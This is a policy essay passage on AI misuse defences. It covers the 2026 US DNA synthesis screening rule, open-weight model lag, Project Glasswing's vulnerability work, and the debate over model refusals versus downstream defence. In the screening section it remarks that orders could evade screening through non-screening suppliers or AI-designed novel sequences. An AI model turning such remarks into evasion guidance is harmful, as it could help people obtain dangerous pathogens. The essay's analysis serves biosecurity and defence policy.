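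On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a rule that covers part of the market for synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy these materials, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

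The rule takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, includes further concerns from American biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule applies only within the United States and only to new benchtop machines, and that it leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the standards agency will get enough money for the work.

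A Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill. Neither bill would directly bind suppliers that sell only abroad, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may still adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

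*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological risks, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% figure applied to the suppliers that screen, and all suppliers were equally easy to reach, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order about 72% of the time. A plotter who knew which suppliers did not screen could reduce that chance to zero by ordering from one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep outsiders from finding out which suppliers those are.

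Gammack explains that most screening systems look for similarity to known threats, but AI can help design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. The federal agency will have to keep updating its tests, or certification will gradually become less reliable.

### Using the lead over open-weight models

Classifiers, access tiers and bans stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters, and nobody can undo the publication. This is one reason Anderljung and Hazell advise against publishing the most dangerous systems. It also means that restrictions on closed models delay misuse only until an open-weight model matches their capabilities.

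Estimates of that time vary with the test. In October 2026, Stephen Casper put it at about six months. In an assessment that covered American models available by August, the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. That was still short of the 22 steps Claude Mythos Preview had averaged in April. The gap of at least 12 points on Artificial Analysis's general index is hard to convert into months.

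In hacking, a six-month lag between open-weight models and the best closed models is substantial. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about two-fifths as long. But if the lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do in six months whatever the best closed model can do today.

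Anthropic expected that the ability to find software flaws with AI would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to using it safely. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. About a month after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. By then, the slow part was the human work of checking each flaw, telling whoever maintained the software, and getting it fixed.

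In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is reasonable, since publishing it would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how serious the ten thousand flaws are.

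The value of the lead depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose they start with 10,000 known flaws and have six months before open-weight models catch up, at which point attackers can use a cheap model to look for the flaws that remain. If defenders halve the number every three months, 2,500 will be left. If halving it takes a year, about 7,100 will be left. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It later offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. If all of that went to the 10,000 flaws, it would come to $3,500 each, but credits do not give the volunteers who maintain much open-source software more time to fix them.

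Governments act more slowly than software companies. The DNA screening policy takes 340 days to come fully into force, almost twice the estimated lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones. An open-weight model could therefore match the biology skills of the best closed models of November 2026 before the policy meant to help contain those skills is fully in force.

### Whether defence belongs in the model

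Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people put too much weight on making models refuse. A persuasive email may have the same text whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so a model asked to write one cannot distinguish the two. Making misuse impossible would require removing so many abilities that the model became useless. They conclude that most of the defence belongs downstream, where the context is easier to see. An email service, for example, can detect that a message comes from a suspicious address and has gone to thousands of strangers.

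They would also rather make society more resilient than keep powerful models in a few hands. Restrictions can fail all at once when a strong model leaks or someone publishes one, and they concentrate power in the companies and governments that keep access.

The argument about context is strongest when a model has no information beyond a single request. The company that runs the model often also knows who the customer is, what else they have asked and whether they have permission to test a network. Companies try to use that context through verification programmes and account monitoring. These measures narrow the gap Narayanan and Kapoor describe but don't close it, since a verified biologist can still have a secret purpose.

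Amodei accepts that every model's safeguards can fail, and he supports DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks, better protective equipment, air purification and faster vaccines. But he would not rely on defence after a biological attack, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people very quickly.

The growth of an epidemic explains Amodei's concern. If cases double every five days, there are about 1,000 times as many after 50 days (ten doublings) as at the start, but only 32 times as many after 25 days. Faster detection is therefore extremely valuable because it allows an earlier response, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for investing in resilience. But hardly any health system can organise a response to a new disease in 25 days, and until that changes, Amodei has good reason to want obstacles earlier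 in the chain.

Anderljung and Hazell's conditions help determine which argument applies to a given misuse. Phishing does limited harm per victim, and email services and banks can stop much of it, so heavy restrictions on using AI to write emails would do more harm than they prevented. A pandemic could kill millions, and the later defences are weak, so restrictions on a narrow range of virology are easier to justify even though they obstruct some honest scientists.

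Open-weight models complicate Amodei's position. If one becomes dangerously capable in biology without lasting safeguards, refusals by closed models will protect much less, and the world will depend on the downstream defences that he thinks are too slow. Better DNA screening and outbreak detection are worth funding on either view. The two sides differ more over how much legitimate use to give up in the meantime.

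### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same broad skills as attackers, but they are often held up at different steps.

In software, having many skills in one system helps defenders a great deal. The system can find a flaw, test it, write a patch and check that the patch works. A patch can protect every copy of a program, so one repair may stop many attackers. OpenAI gave SpecterOps, a security firm, early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The firm's chief technology officer said the model took less than a day to do a job that earlier models had failed to do in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI also used the model to find more than 400 serious flaws in the core of one popular operating system.

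But a patch protects only those who install it. A hospital may have to test an update before applying it to equipment that patients depend on, and an old device may get no updates because its maker no longer exists. An attacker needs nobody's permission and can concentrate on whoever is slowest to update. Amodei thinks defence has some hope of keeping up with attack in cyberspace if people invest in it. Defence seems most likely to keep up at large companies that update quickly, and least likely at small organisations with old equipment and no security staff.

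Making AI refuse requests is less effective against fraud, because AI has already made each approach so cheap. In the earlier example of an AI-written approach, a fraudster had to take at least $120 from a victim to make a profit, with $100 covering the cost of collecting the money and $20 the cost of writing and sending the messages. Doubling the message cost would raise the threshold to only $140, while doubling the collection cost would raise it to $220. So a bank that delays suspicious transfers, or an app store that examines how an app takes payment, may do more good than a developer that makes its model slightly harder to misuse. Banks and app stores can also use AI to spot suspicious patterns, though they will sometimes hold up a payment that someone urgently needs.

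AI helps defend against biological attacks mainly before they happen. Models can help design vaccines and look for signs of an outbreak, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccines. Attackers face physical obstacles too, but once they overcome them, a contagious disease spreads without further work, while defenders have to reach a whole population. Gronvall wants more money for screening, vaccines and hospital preparedness. The last two would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth having even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon.

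Under a repressive government, ordinary people gain much less from AI than their rulers do. A model can help a journalist search leaked documents, but it can't give citizens their own register of every phone call in the country. The state has the data, the police and often influence over the companies. In Mali, restoring a warrant requirement would restrain the surveillance platform more than any model's refusal would, but only if a court could enforce it against the intelligence service.
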